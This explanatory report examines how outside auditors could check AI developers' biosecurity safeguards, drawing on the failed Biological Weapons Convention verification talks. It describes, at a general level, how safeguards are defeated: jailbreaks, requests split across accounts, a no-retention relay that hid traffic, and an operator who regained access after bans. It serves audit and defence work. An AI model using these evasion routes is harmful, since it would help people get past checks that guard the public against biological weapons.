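# Auditing AI Biosecurity Safeguards: Lessons from Biological Weapons Verification

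## AI biosecurity safeguards and the ban on biological weapons

AI biosecurity safeguards are measures to stop a general-purpose AI model from helping someone make or use a biological weapon, which is a disease-causing organism or toxin put to hostile use. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, design these safeguards and largely decide how much outsiders learn about them. In an audit, an outside party with access to non-public information checks a developer's safety claims.

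The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but provides no inspectors to check whether its members comply. Inspectors would have to examine work that is mostly legitimate, much of it commercially secret and some of it dangerous even to describe. The same is true of the biology that people do with AI models, so the long argument over how to verify the BWC is a useful but imperfect precedent for AI auditors.

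### How a model could help a weapon maker

In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, distinguishes two dangers of AI systems that operate specialised biological software. The first is that a model may lower the barrier to entry by explaining techniques, troubleshooting and choosing the right software, so that a person with little training gets further than they would alone. The second is that a model may raise the ceiling of harm by helping experts design something that was previously out of their reach.

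A model can attack a computer network by itself, but a biological weapon still requires a person with materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, from the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, therefore treats the danger as a matter of degree. The quantity of interest is "uplift", or how much more a person achieves with a model than without one.

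The largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory found little uplift among beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus from gene therapy. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

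Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance could produce. Model users did somewhat better in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. They also tended to get further before they failed, and a larger share of the model group got through at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would be a hindrance, to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

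So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and its models are more than a year old. SecureBio's index of biological test scores has since risen with successive generations of models, even when refusals count against a model. But these scores are weak evidence of how much models help people in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) points out that most earlier biology benchmarks ask a model a single question. Working with a model for weeks is quite different. The trial also does not show how well safeguards work, because participants did not have to get past any classifiers.

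The best recent evidence on skilled users comes from Anthropic, which asked teams that included specialists to work on demanding research scenarios with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with the less capable Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model remained below its threshold for help with novel biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden leap in capability.

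Anthropic justifies its safeguards by uncertainty about how much its models could help with dangerous research. It applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution when it released the model in 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that models of that generation clearly could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with such research, but that the company can no longer offer the same assurance about current models.

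### The layers of safeguard

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on November 9, 2026, presents the company's two top models as the same underlying model, so comparing them shows what safeguards add. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity have to apply for it. A user who defeated all of Fable's biology safeguards would have at least the biological help that Mythos gives to approved customers.

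In refusal training, developers train the model itself on examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals, then reward it for declining such requests while still answering harmless ones. This changes the model's behavior but leaves its knowledge in place. A little further training on harmful material can undo it, and cleverly worded prompts, or "jailbreaks", can get around it, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) acknowledges. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, but vaccine researchers need many of the same facts, and a model may work out the missing ones from what remains.

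A classifier is a separate model that screens users' requests or the main model's answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It typically gives each text a score, and the developer sets the score that triggers a block. Lowering this threshold stops more dangerous requests but also denies legitimate biologists more of the answers they need.

Anthropic has already changed Fable's limits on biology content once. It launched Fable 5, the first model under that name, with a very broad biology classifier because refining it first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It then rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate forbidden from permitted content, to allow more benign uses. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported that August that the change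 cut biology blocks by about 85%, while dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked. An audit of the classifier from July would therefore have been out of date by September.

Users can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions or spread it over several accounts, so developers also monitor accounts over time and ban offenders. One Anthropic case shows both the value and the limits of this approach. In May 2026, the company's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering a virus in worrying ways. Investigators at Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. Many of the scientists had ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform ran part of its traffic through a service that retains no data, which hid the content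 of that traffic. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other developers and governments. The operator regained access within days and later reworked the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

Anthropic built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons and intentionally let some other work through. Two researchers therefore met little obstruction when they used Claude to design or redesign toxins, in projects with largely therapeutic aims. Anthropic concluded that in such fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because nobody can reliably infer a user's intent from technical questions. It instead uses vetted access, checking who customers are and what they want the model for before loosening the safeguards. Biomedical organisations apply for access to Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

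The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, several of them in state-backed research, and the company does not assert that they intended harm. Vetting that confirmed only a real affiliation and a plausible project would have revealed little about where their results might end up.

The last layer is the protection of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. Classifiers, account monitoring and vetting all operate on systems that the developer controls, so a thief who copied the weights could run the model without these safeguards and train it to stop refusing requests. Anyone who downloads published weights can do the same.

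Developers stack these layers because each one misses some dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining safeguards that fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose that three layers each miss one dangerous request in ten. If their failures are independent, one dangerous request in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same requests because a single disguise fools them, one in ten gets through. An auditor who tests each layer separately cannot determine which of these rates is closer to the truth.

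### Four kinds of sensitive information

An audit of these layers touches four kinds of information that can do damage if they leak.

- **Business secrets** include the classifier's rules and thresholds, the training methods and the customer list, all of which would help a competitor.
- **Hazardous biological detail** turns up in the tests themselves. A good test question points to what is worth asking, and when a safeguard fails, the tester is left holding the harmful answer.
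- **Methods of defeating the safeguard** are what red-teaming produces, that is, attacking the safeguard with the developer's permission. A jailbreak in an audit report works for every reader until the developer closes the gap.
- **Users' private data** fill the logs. Blocked conversations include those of legitimate researchers whom the classifier stopped by mistake, and some of these contain unpublished work.

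A developer can agree to show an auditor its own business secrets, but it has no comparable right to share its customers' conversations or to accept risks on behalf of everyone a leaked method could endanger. Secrecy also weakens the evidence that reaches the public. When Anthropic published its biology cases, it withheld the names of the institutions and countries and the details of the agents and techniques, partly because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. The reasons are good, but without this information readers cannot check the company's account.

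### A ban on purposes

The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited only the use of biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The BWC also banned developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring them. Article I covers biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, along with equipment for delivering them as weapons. The drafters worded the ban this way because doctors and vaccine makers need to work with dangerous organisms. A vaccine laboratory can therefore lawfully keep a small culture of a pathogen, but keeping a tank of it with no peaceful use would violate the treaty.

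Because the treaty bans purposes, states don't have to amend it each time biologists invent a technique. Member states meeting at the United Nations (2011) reaffirmed that Article I covers all relevant scientific developments. But a ban on purposes is also hard to enforce. A visitor who finds a pathogen in a freezer learns almost nothing about compliance and has to infer the purpose from quantities, equipment, records and the staff's answers.

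The treaty does not provide for inspectors. Tucker writes in *The Fifth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC)* that it "lacks any formal measures" to ensure compliance, and an attempt to add an inspection agreement collapsed in 2001. Members have been asked to exchange yearly declarations since 1987. Beyond these, a state that suspects a violation has two options. Article V commits members to consult one another and to cooperate in solving problems that arise under the treaty, either directly or through international procedures. Under Article VI, a state may take a complaint and whatever evidence it has to the UN Security Council, and members must cooperate if the Council opens an investigation.

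Both routes are weak against a determined violator. Consultation yields only what the accused government chooses to reveal. To use the Security Council route, the accuser must bring evidence that an inspection might have supplied, and any of the five permanent members can veto the investigation. Accusations therefore go unresolved. Tucker reports that at the 2001 review conference the head of the American delegation, John Bolton, accused six states, four of them members of the treaty, of violations, and that several delegations led by Iran objected to language on non-compliance in the final declaration. The treaty gave the conference no way to determine who was right.

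### Two programmes behind the treaty

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, along with the United States and Britain, and it expanded its weapons programme after signing. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation with a civilian pharmaceutical front. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned the true purpose only after promotion into an inner circle. Staff who answered honestly could therefore have misled an inspector.

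In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the consultation went no further. The Soviet Union had a veto at the Security Council. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1992, after defectors had described it to Western governments.

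Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 and ratified it only in 1991, under the terms that ended the Gulf War. In between, it produced biological agents and loaded them into bombs and missile warheads. After the war, the Security Council's ceasefire resolution gave UN inspectors powers far beyond those in the BWC. Even so, Iraq denied until 1995 that it had had an offensive programme.

An auditor of Fable's safeguards has one advantage over the people who watched Soviet laboratories, because the capability is not in dispute. Anthropic offers it to approved customers as Mythos. Anthropic also differs from a suspected state in that nobody accuses it of building weapons. It claims to stop its customers from building them, and the people who might prove it wrong are hidden among a great many ordinary scientists. The auditor has to rely on the company, which holds most of the evidence and can change the safeguards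 after the audit. An outsider needs a way to establish whether the safeguards do what Anthropic claims, and to convince others of the answer, without spreading the secrets that the audit exposes.

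## Deciding what an audit has to prove

An auditor cannot check the claim "Our model has strong biology safeguards," because the developer could call any failed test an exception. Before anyone designs a test or negotiates access, the developer and the auditor need to agree on a claim that a test could disprove. The diplomats who tried to add inspections to the BWC never agreed on one, partly because claims about quantities, which are the easiest to check, do not work in biology.

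### Material that inspectors can count

Nuclear inspectors rely on material accountancy. A state declares how much plutonium or enriched uranium it holds, inspectors measure the stock, and the state has to explain any difference. Chemical inspectors can do much the same with declared stocks of listed chemicals. In both cases, inspectors can test the claim that nobody has diverted material to weapons by checking whether the measured amount matches the declared one.

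Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022) write in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* that biology "defies material accountancy", a phrase they borrow from the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos. Organisms replicate, and a culture that doubled every hour would grow about 16-million-fold in a day if its nutrients lasted. An inspector who found every vial in its declared place on Monday would therefore know little about how much material there was on Tuesday. Someone could also take a trace from a freezer without leaving a measurable shortfall.

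Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that a state no longer needs a stockpile. It could keep starter cultures, take over a legitimate factory when it decided to attack, and grow a substantial quantity of agent within days. A few kilograms, widely dispersed, could sicken or kill many thousands of people, and the equipment to make them might fit in one room. Ward was deputy head of the American delegation to the inspection talks and criticizes them, but supporters of inspections accept much of this technical assessment.

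Counting equipment cannot replace counting material. Lentzos (2015) points out in *3D BIO* that fermenters, centrifuges and freeze-dryers are in public, private and commercial laboratories everywhere. Delegations at later treaty talks concluded that they could learn from the nuclear and chemical regimes but could not "cut and paste" measures from them, according to a daily report by the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP).

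### Two meanings of verification

Governments have drawn two conclusions from these facts since the treaty's first negotiations. Some hold that nobody can verify the BWC because a violator can hide so much in so small a space. Others concede that biological inspectors will never match the accuracy of nuclear ones, but think that declarations, visits and investigations can still build satisfactory confidence. Lentzos notes that this second group uses "verification" to mean the activities themselves, however much assurance they provide.

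So the two camps were partly arguing about the word "verification". American officials blocked negotiations in 1991, arguing that no international body could verify compliance. The Clinton administration shared their doubts but decided, as Ward recounts, that an agreement short of verification could still deter violations by making biological work more open. By 2001 most Western governments had stopped saying "verification" and spoke of "enhancing confidence" instead.

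The underlying disagreement was about whether weak evidence is worth having. A clean inspection report that a cheating state could also have obtained does harm if other states relax because of it. The inspection does good if preparing for it makes cheating slower, more expensive and more likely to be exposed. Which effect is larger depends on whether readers know how much the report proves, and this was hard for them to know because the second camp tended not to state the level of assurance.

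### How VEREX judged the candidate measures

In 1991, the treaty's members compromised by setting up a technical group of government experts, usually called VEREX. It met four times in Geneva in 1992 and 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) covers 21 candidate measures, from reading scientific journals and studying satellite images to interviewing staff, taking samples, giving workers medical examinations and leaving monitoring instruments on site.

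The experts judged each measure by six criteria. Three concerned effectiveness: the amount and quality of information the measure provides, whether it can distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, and whether it can settle doubts about compliance. The other three concerned burden: the technology and staff the measure requires, its financial, legal and safety implications, and its effects on legitimate science and commercial secrets.

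They also adopted two terms from medical testing, sensitivity and specificity. A measure's sensitivity is the chance that it detects a violation when there is one. Its specificity is the chance that it raises no alarm when there is no violation, so low specificity leads to false accusations against innocent laboratories.

Many of the 21 measures looked poor on at least one count. Satellites cover a lot of ground, but the experts rated their chance of detecting a violation as low because microbiology has no distinctive outward appearance. Sampling soil, air or water outside a site's fence could produce many false alarms and many misses, and inspectors might never learn where an organism had come from. No state was likely to declare a forbidden activity, but declarations were still useful because omitting a facility that others knew about gave grounds for questions. The experts expressed these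 assessments in words such as "low" and "may help", without estimating probabilities.

VEREX concluded that no single measure could reliably separate prohibited from permitted activity. The experts then examined five combinations of measures and found some benefits beyond those of the individual measures. If a state's declarations match what outsiders learn from publications, laws and trade data, that is a good sign of compliance, while a mismatch is a reason for concern. Background information from a declaration can also make an inspection shorter and less confrontational. But some weaknesses remained in every combination, and in some cases combining measures made the limitations worse. The experts did not try to assess all possible combinations and stressed that their five were examples, not a proposed inspection system.

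The experts concluded that some of the measures would help to strengthen the convention. Ward calls the results "vague and inconclusive", which is harsh on the technical work but fair about the conclusion. Their mandate was to find measures that could "determine" whether a state was breaking the treaty. They replied that measures could be useful "to varying degrees", but no one had told them what degree would be enough. A conference in 1994 nevertheless created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding agreement. The group's mandate (reproduced in Dando and Whitby, 2025) included the measures from the VEREX report and required them to be reliable, cost-effective and non-discriminatory.

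### The dispute over lists and thresholds

VEREX also left open which organisms inspectors should look for, and in what amounts. A paper annexed to its report treated agreed lists as a precondition for many of the measures, though a difficult one to meet. It described two ways of setting quantities. Negotiators could base them on how much agent an army would need, but that amount changes with the scenario and with advances in biotechnology. Or they could base them on how much peaceful users make, but this gives no figure for an organism such as the smallpox virus, which nobody produces commercially.

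Russia pressed the matter in the Ad Hoc Group from 1995. By Ward's account, it had made "definitions of terms and objective criteria" a condition of its support for negotiations. It proposed to define more than a dozen of the treaty's terms, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had violated the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted the list of dangerous agents to be definitive, while others wanted it to give examples. Finally, it proposed threshold quantities. A facility holding less than the threshold would count as compliant, and one holding more would be under suspicion.

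Opponents said that the proposed threshold and list would create legal "safe harbours". Article I of the BWC forbids even a single vial held without a peaceful justification. Under a threshold, the owner could refuse inspection because the amount was small, even though the vial could seed a much larger culture within days. An engineered organism missing from the list would not be covered at all.

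Ward infers from Russia's negotiating positions that it wanted to protect a continuing weapons programme, but this remains a suspicion. Whatever the motive, its proposals responded to a real difficulty. Without an agreed list or numerical threshold, an inspector has to make a judgement that the inspected state can always dispute.

The argument took a lot of time. At one session the Ad Hoc Group spent six of its 20 meetings on definitions and criteria, almost as many as the seven it spent on compliance measures. In 2001 Tóth, who also chaired these talks, offered a compromise text that defined a biological weapon by repeating Article I and did little to address thresholds. Russia was still dissatisfied when the negotiations collapsed that summer.

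### Refusal scores and banned topics

AI developers have their own version of the threshold. When Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it claimed a 98% refusal rate for bioweapons requests, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). The figure means little without the list of requests used in the test, because a model can refuse nearly every direct request for a weapon and still answer the same question when it is phrased as vaccine research.

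Even with a well-chosen list, the number would not measure safety. If each attempt at a forbidden question had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal, which usually makes success more likely.

A fixed list of banned topics is open to the same objection as Russia's list of agents. A developer could block everything on it and declare the model safe, while users could still ask about whatever the drafters had overlooked. Publishing the list would also show users which topics it didn't cover and tempt developers to tune their classifiers to it.

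The parallel is weaker in two respects. A treaty threshold would have given a state legal grounds to refuse further questions, but a benchmark score gives a developer no such right unless a law or contract makes it the pass mark. AI developers also can't do without definitions, because a classifier needs some written account of what to block. VEREX's annexed paper suggested a sensible middle course of illustrative lists that help inspectors carry out particular measures without redefining the offence. In an AI audit, the auditor would keep a private set of test requests and renew it, while the claim under test would still concern help towards a weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for auditors to choose their own metrics rather than merely confirm the company's, and to protect the criteria against gaming.

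### Checking that something works

The hardest task for biological inspectors was to support the claim that no weapons program existed. Finding no violations in ten laboratories provides little evidence about an eleventh that nobody declared. An AI auditor can attack a safeguard that the developer says exists. If the attack succeeds, the safeguard has failed in that instance, and nobody has to work out what the developer intended.

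This advantage shrinks as the claim gets broader. The claim that there is no easy way past the classifier is again a negative, so failed attacks can support it but never prove it. Showing that no unguarded copy of the model is running anywhere in the company is close to the problem of ruling out an undeclared laboratory. An auditor therefore gains a lot from narrow claims, provided that together they establish the broad one.

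The usual way to combine the evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries, and Britain's Ministry of Defence has a standard definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for AI misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model could not give dangerous help even without safeguards. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model might be able to and argues that the safeguards prevent it. Anthropic can no longer confidently make the inability argument for its current models, so it has to show that its safeguards are sufficient.

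Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a control case for an imaginary developer. Its top claim is that the model, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a stated threshold. They divide this into smaller claims until each one is testable, and most of the evidence comes from a single procedure:

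1. Specialists write a set of requests that represents a path to causing harm.
2. A red team tries to get the requests answered and records how many hours each success takes. Graders score every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model gives.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. The testers keep their accounts, but they learn when they would have lost them, and the developer adds the hours that a separate team needed to get round a ban.
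4. The developer feeds the result into an "uplift model". This combines estimates of how a novice's chance of success grows with time and of how long such people would persist. Its output is the extra risk compared with a world without the AI model.

If getting past the safeguards takes more time than the answers would save, a novice has little reason to bother. The format is useful because it shows where each number enters the argument, and so where an auditor can challenge it. The weakest numbers are the estimates of persistence, which come from surveys of experts because few people have ever attempted such a thing. The example also covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Anthropic's published biology cases involved trained scientists, for whom the result could be quite different. Since the developer writes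 the safety case, an auditor has to look for missing claims as well as false ones.

### Four levels of assurance

A precise claim can still rest on thin evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels apply to the audit rather than the developer, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

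| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with classifiers on or off; company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled prompting; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
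| 2. Moderate | At least months; some access to model internals; safety cases, sample logs and staff interviews | Careless practice; cherry-picked results; some mismatches between the audited and deployed models | Problems in unsampled systems; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware; collusion |
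| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs and copies without safeguards | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

At level 1 the auditor relies largely on what the company says. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence of a particular danger, and it would apply only to those three weeks. Level 2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for instance by repeating some of the company's tests. At level 3 the auditor can examine everything the company does, but a determined sceptic could still suspect a very elaborate deception. Level 4, which Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade", is meant to satisfy that sceptic. They have in mind agreements between rivals such as the United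 States and China.

In January 2026 they considered level 1 the peak of existing practice. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. By their estimates, which they call very uncertain, a level 1 audit costs $300,000–$600,000, a level 2 audit costs about $1 million or more, and the higher levels cost several million dollars a year.

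The scale gives auditors a common way to say how much confidence a clean result justifies, which VEREX lacked. It does not attach a probability to the result. A single label can also mislead when an audit has tested one claim thoroughly and taken another on trust, so an auditor would do better to state the level for each claim.

### One vague claim as five testable ones

Suppose a developer that claims to have "strong biology safeguards" agrees to replace the phrase with claims that evidence could refute. The five claims below draw on the safety case of Clymer and colleagues and the audit methods of Brundage and colleagues. The figures are invented for illustration, and a real developer would have to justify its own.

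1. *Every route to the model passes through the biology classifier, except for a named programme of vetted users.* The routes include the public app, the interface for programmers, cloud resellers and versions built for individual customers, which may have different guardrails. The auditor sends the same test requests down each one. A full answer on any route to a request that the main service blocks would refute the claim. So would billing or computing records of a deployment that the developer had left off its list.

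2. *The classifier blocks at least 99% of the dangerous requests in a set that the developer has never seen.* A rate clearly below 99% refutes this, and the auditor needs enough requests to tell the difference. The pattern of misses matters too. If they all concern one difficult step in making a weapon, the average conceals the worst possible failure. The developer should also commit to a maximum rate of wrongly blocked harmless requests, or it could pass by refusing to discuss biology.

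3. *A novice with less than $30,000 would need at least 200 hours to get useful answers to most of the set.* Red-teamers are usually more skilled than novices, so their times give a cautious estimate. An expert who succeeds in 20 hours leaves the claim without support, and a novice who does so refutes it. A cheap "universal jailbreak", a simple recipe that makes the model answer any question, would refute it as well, because a buyer does not have to repeat the seller's work.

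4. *The model, the classifier and its blocking threshold are the same in public service as in the test.* Auditors can compare statistical signatures of the audited and public models' outputs, a level 2 method. A mismatch would refute the claim, as would a log entry showing that someone moved the threshold after the test. A revision like the one that Anthropic made to Fable's classifier should reopen the audit. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold.

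5. *The developer stops a working attack, or restricts access to the model, within 30 days of discovering it.* Clymer and colleagues also use a month, as an arbitrary stand-in, and add a demanding condition: the risk must stay below the threshold for that month even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. Dated records make the claim easy to refute. If someone reported an attack on March 1 and it still works on April 1, the developer has missed its deadline. The auditor can also report a new attack and wait. A ban that the attacker gets round within days, as the operator in Anthropic's May case did, should not count as a fix.

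The auditor has to read the five results together, because a 99% block rate gives no protection on a route that the classifier does not cover, and a slow response is more dangerous when attacks are easy to find. The developer also needs to make a claim about the security of the model's weights, which none of the five results covers.

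## Why the negotiations on inspecting for biological weapons collapsed

A developer and an auditor who both want an audit could write testable claims like these in a few meetings, but the members of the BWC spent more than six years trying to agree on inspections. They stopped in 2001 without an agreement, a date for further talks or even a joint report on their work. Participants have since blamed the American government, the Russian government, the developing countries and the terms on which the talks began, and the record supports part of each account.

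### A mandate in four parts

The September 1994 conference told the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding agreement, which delegates came to call the Protocol. According to Ward, the mandate had four parts because each had sponsors who would not start negotiating without it. Western governments wanted measures to promote compliance, meaning declarations and inspections. A related part covered the yearly confidence-building declarations. Russia insisted on definitions and criteria. The Non-Aligned Movement, which Ward describes as a group of developing countries and China, insisted on measures to carry out Article X of the treaty.

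Article X commits members to exchange biological equipment, materials and know-how for peaceful purposes. It can conflict with Article III, which forbids them from helping anyone acquire biological weapons. Western states apply Article III through export licences, and since 1984 they have coordinated their licensing rules through the Australia Group, an informal association. When a Western government refused to sell Iran a fermenter, it believed it was obeying Article III, while Iran saw a breach of Article X.

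The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so any delegation could block the result. Western states could not get inspections without satisfying Russia on definitions and the developing countries on trade. Ward calls the last two parts of the mandate "Trojan horses" and says Western diplomats saw the danger and hoped to contain it later.

### Six years of drafting

Delegates from more than 50 countries began meeting in Geneva in January 1995. They spent most of the first two years on theoretical discussion (Tucker, 1998, *Strengthening the BWC*). In 1997 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, combined the group's working papers into a single draft, the "rolling text", which delegations then revised session by session, putting square brackets around any disputed wording. By that September the draft had 253 pages, and the number of brackets was growing as fast as the text. By the spring of 2001 it had 343 pages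 and about 1,400 brackets.

The United States contributed little in the early years because its own agencies could not agree. The departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce wanted few inspections and a high standard of evidence for launching one, to protect biodefence work and business secrets. The National Security Council staff wanted more intrusive inspections. For three years the American delegation had no agreed instructions and could not circulate substantive papers.

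US department heads settled on a compromise in January 1998, when the United States was preparing for war over Iraq's defiance of UN weapons inspectors. The United States would accept compulsory visits to clear up problems in a state's declarations, but not visits to sites chosen at random. It later accepted random visits too, provided they were meant to promote openness and not to check declarations. According to Ward, the agencies kept arguing until 2000. One faction, like the European Union, wanted to adapt the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), with broad declarations, random inspections and a large organisation to run them. The other thought biology was too different for that and wanted limited declarations, a small organisation and strong powers to investigate specific accusations.

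### What the compromise text required

On March 30, 2001, Tóth presented a compromise text of about 210 pages that chose one solution for each major dispute. He told delegates he meant to make "all delegations unhappy", since a balanced package would require concessions from everyone. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001) describes the text's main provisions and the reaction to them.

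States would first have made declarations. Each would have summarised any offensive weapons programme it had run between 1946 and its entry into the BWC. China wanted the period to start in 1925, which would have covered Japan's wartime programme. States would also have declared certain biodefence sites every year, including those that studied how agents cause disease or spread through the air. The threshold was 15 person-years of work or more than 15 staff. States with no site of that size would have declared smaller ones, with more than two staff or two person-years of experimental work. A state with a large site might therefore have been allowed to leave out a ten-person laboratory that a state without one would have had to declare.

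Inspectors would then have visited some declared sites, chosen at random. Under the text, the host state would have had full control over what they saw on these "transparency visits". They could not have taken samples or mentioned in their report that the host had refused a request. New Zealand, the Netherlands and Norway wanted the visits to test whether declarations were accurate, but the text described them only as a way to increase confidence in the "consistency" of declarations.

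If one state had doubts about another's declaration, it could have started a clarification procedure:

1. The questioned state would have 30 days to answer in writing.
2. If the answer did not settle the matter, the two sides would hold consultations. The questioned state could offer a visit at any point.
3. If it offered none, the head of the new inspection organisation could suggest that it do so.
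4. After 21 days without an offer, the case would go to the organisation's governing body, the Executive Council. The council could order a visit by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote.

A state that used all the time it was allowed would have had at least seven weeks to clean up a site before the council took up the case. If the doubt concerned an undeclared site, the state could choose a looser consultation process instead. Western delegations still valued this procedure highly. Tóth reported that one side considered clarification visits "the single most important activity in the Protocol", because they would focus inspectors on particular doubts, while the other side thought them unnecessary.

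The last measure was a challenge investigation, which would follow a formal accusation that a state had broken the treaty. Delegations argued at length over how such an investigation should start. Under a "red-light" rule, it would go ahead unless the council voted to stop it, while a "green-light" rule would require the council to approve it first.

Suppose the council has 40 members and all of them vote. Under a red-light rule that requires three-quarters of the votes to block an investigation, the accuser needs only 11 members who refuse to block it. Under a green-light rule that requires a simple majority to approve one, the accuser needs 21 members willing to vote openly against the accused state. The red-light rule therefore favours states that fear missing a violation, while the green-light rule favours states that fear harassment or espionage. The European Union wanted the red-light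 rule throughout. Many non-aligned countries preferred the green-light rule, as did the United States in its 1998 position.

Tóth proposed a compromise in which the voting rule depended on the type of investigation. If a state alleged that someone had used biological weapons on its own territory, an investigation would proceed unless three-quarters of the council objected. An investigation of a suspect facility would proceed only if the council voted to approve it. A state could therefore get inspectors to the scene of an attack quickly, but it would need political support to send them to the laboratory that might have prepared the attack.

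### The spring session and the American rejection

About 40 countries had welcomed Tóth's compromise text as a basis for negotiation by the end of the session, which ran from April 23 to May 11. On May 4, seven other countries, including China, Iran and Pakistan, called for a return to the earlier draft, known as the rolling text. They softened their position in the last week, when they submitted comments on Tóth's proposals and joined informal talks about them. Iran said it would discuss the compromise as long as the rolling text was kept as a "safety net". The United States said almost nothing while the new administration of George W. Bush reviewed its policy. Iran complained that it could not make concessions and then "be surprised at the last stage".

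On July 25, the third day of the next session, Ambassador Donald Mahley, head of the American delegation, unexpectedly announced that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his reasons in full. He argued that the Protocol would do little to deter violators and would put business and biodefence secrets at risk. He also accused other delegations of trying to dismantle export controls, and said that parts of the text would hinder ratification by the US Senate.

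Most governments were unwilling to continue without the United States. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that delegates spent the rest of the session, which ended on August 17, on a procedural report of their work. They agreed on most of it, including that their mandate was still valid, but the report failed because they could not agree on whether to blame the United States, even indirectly.

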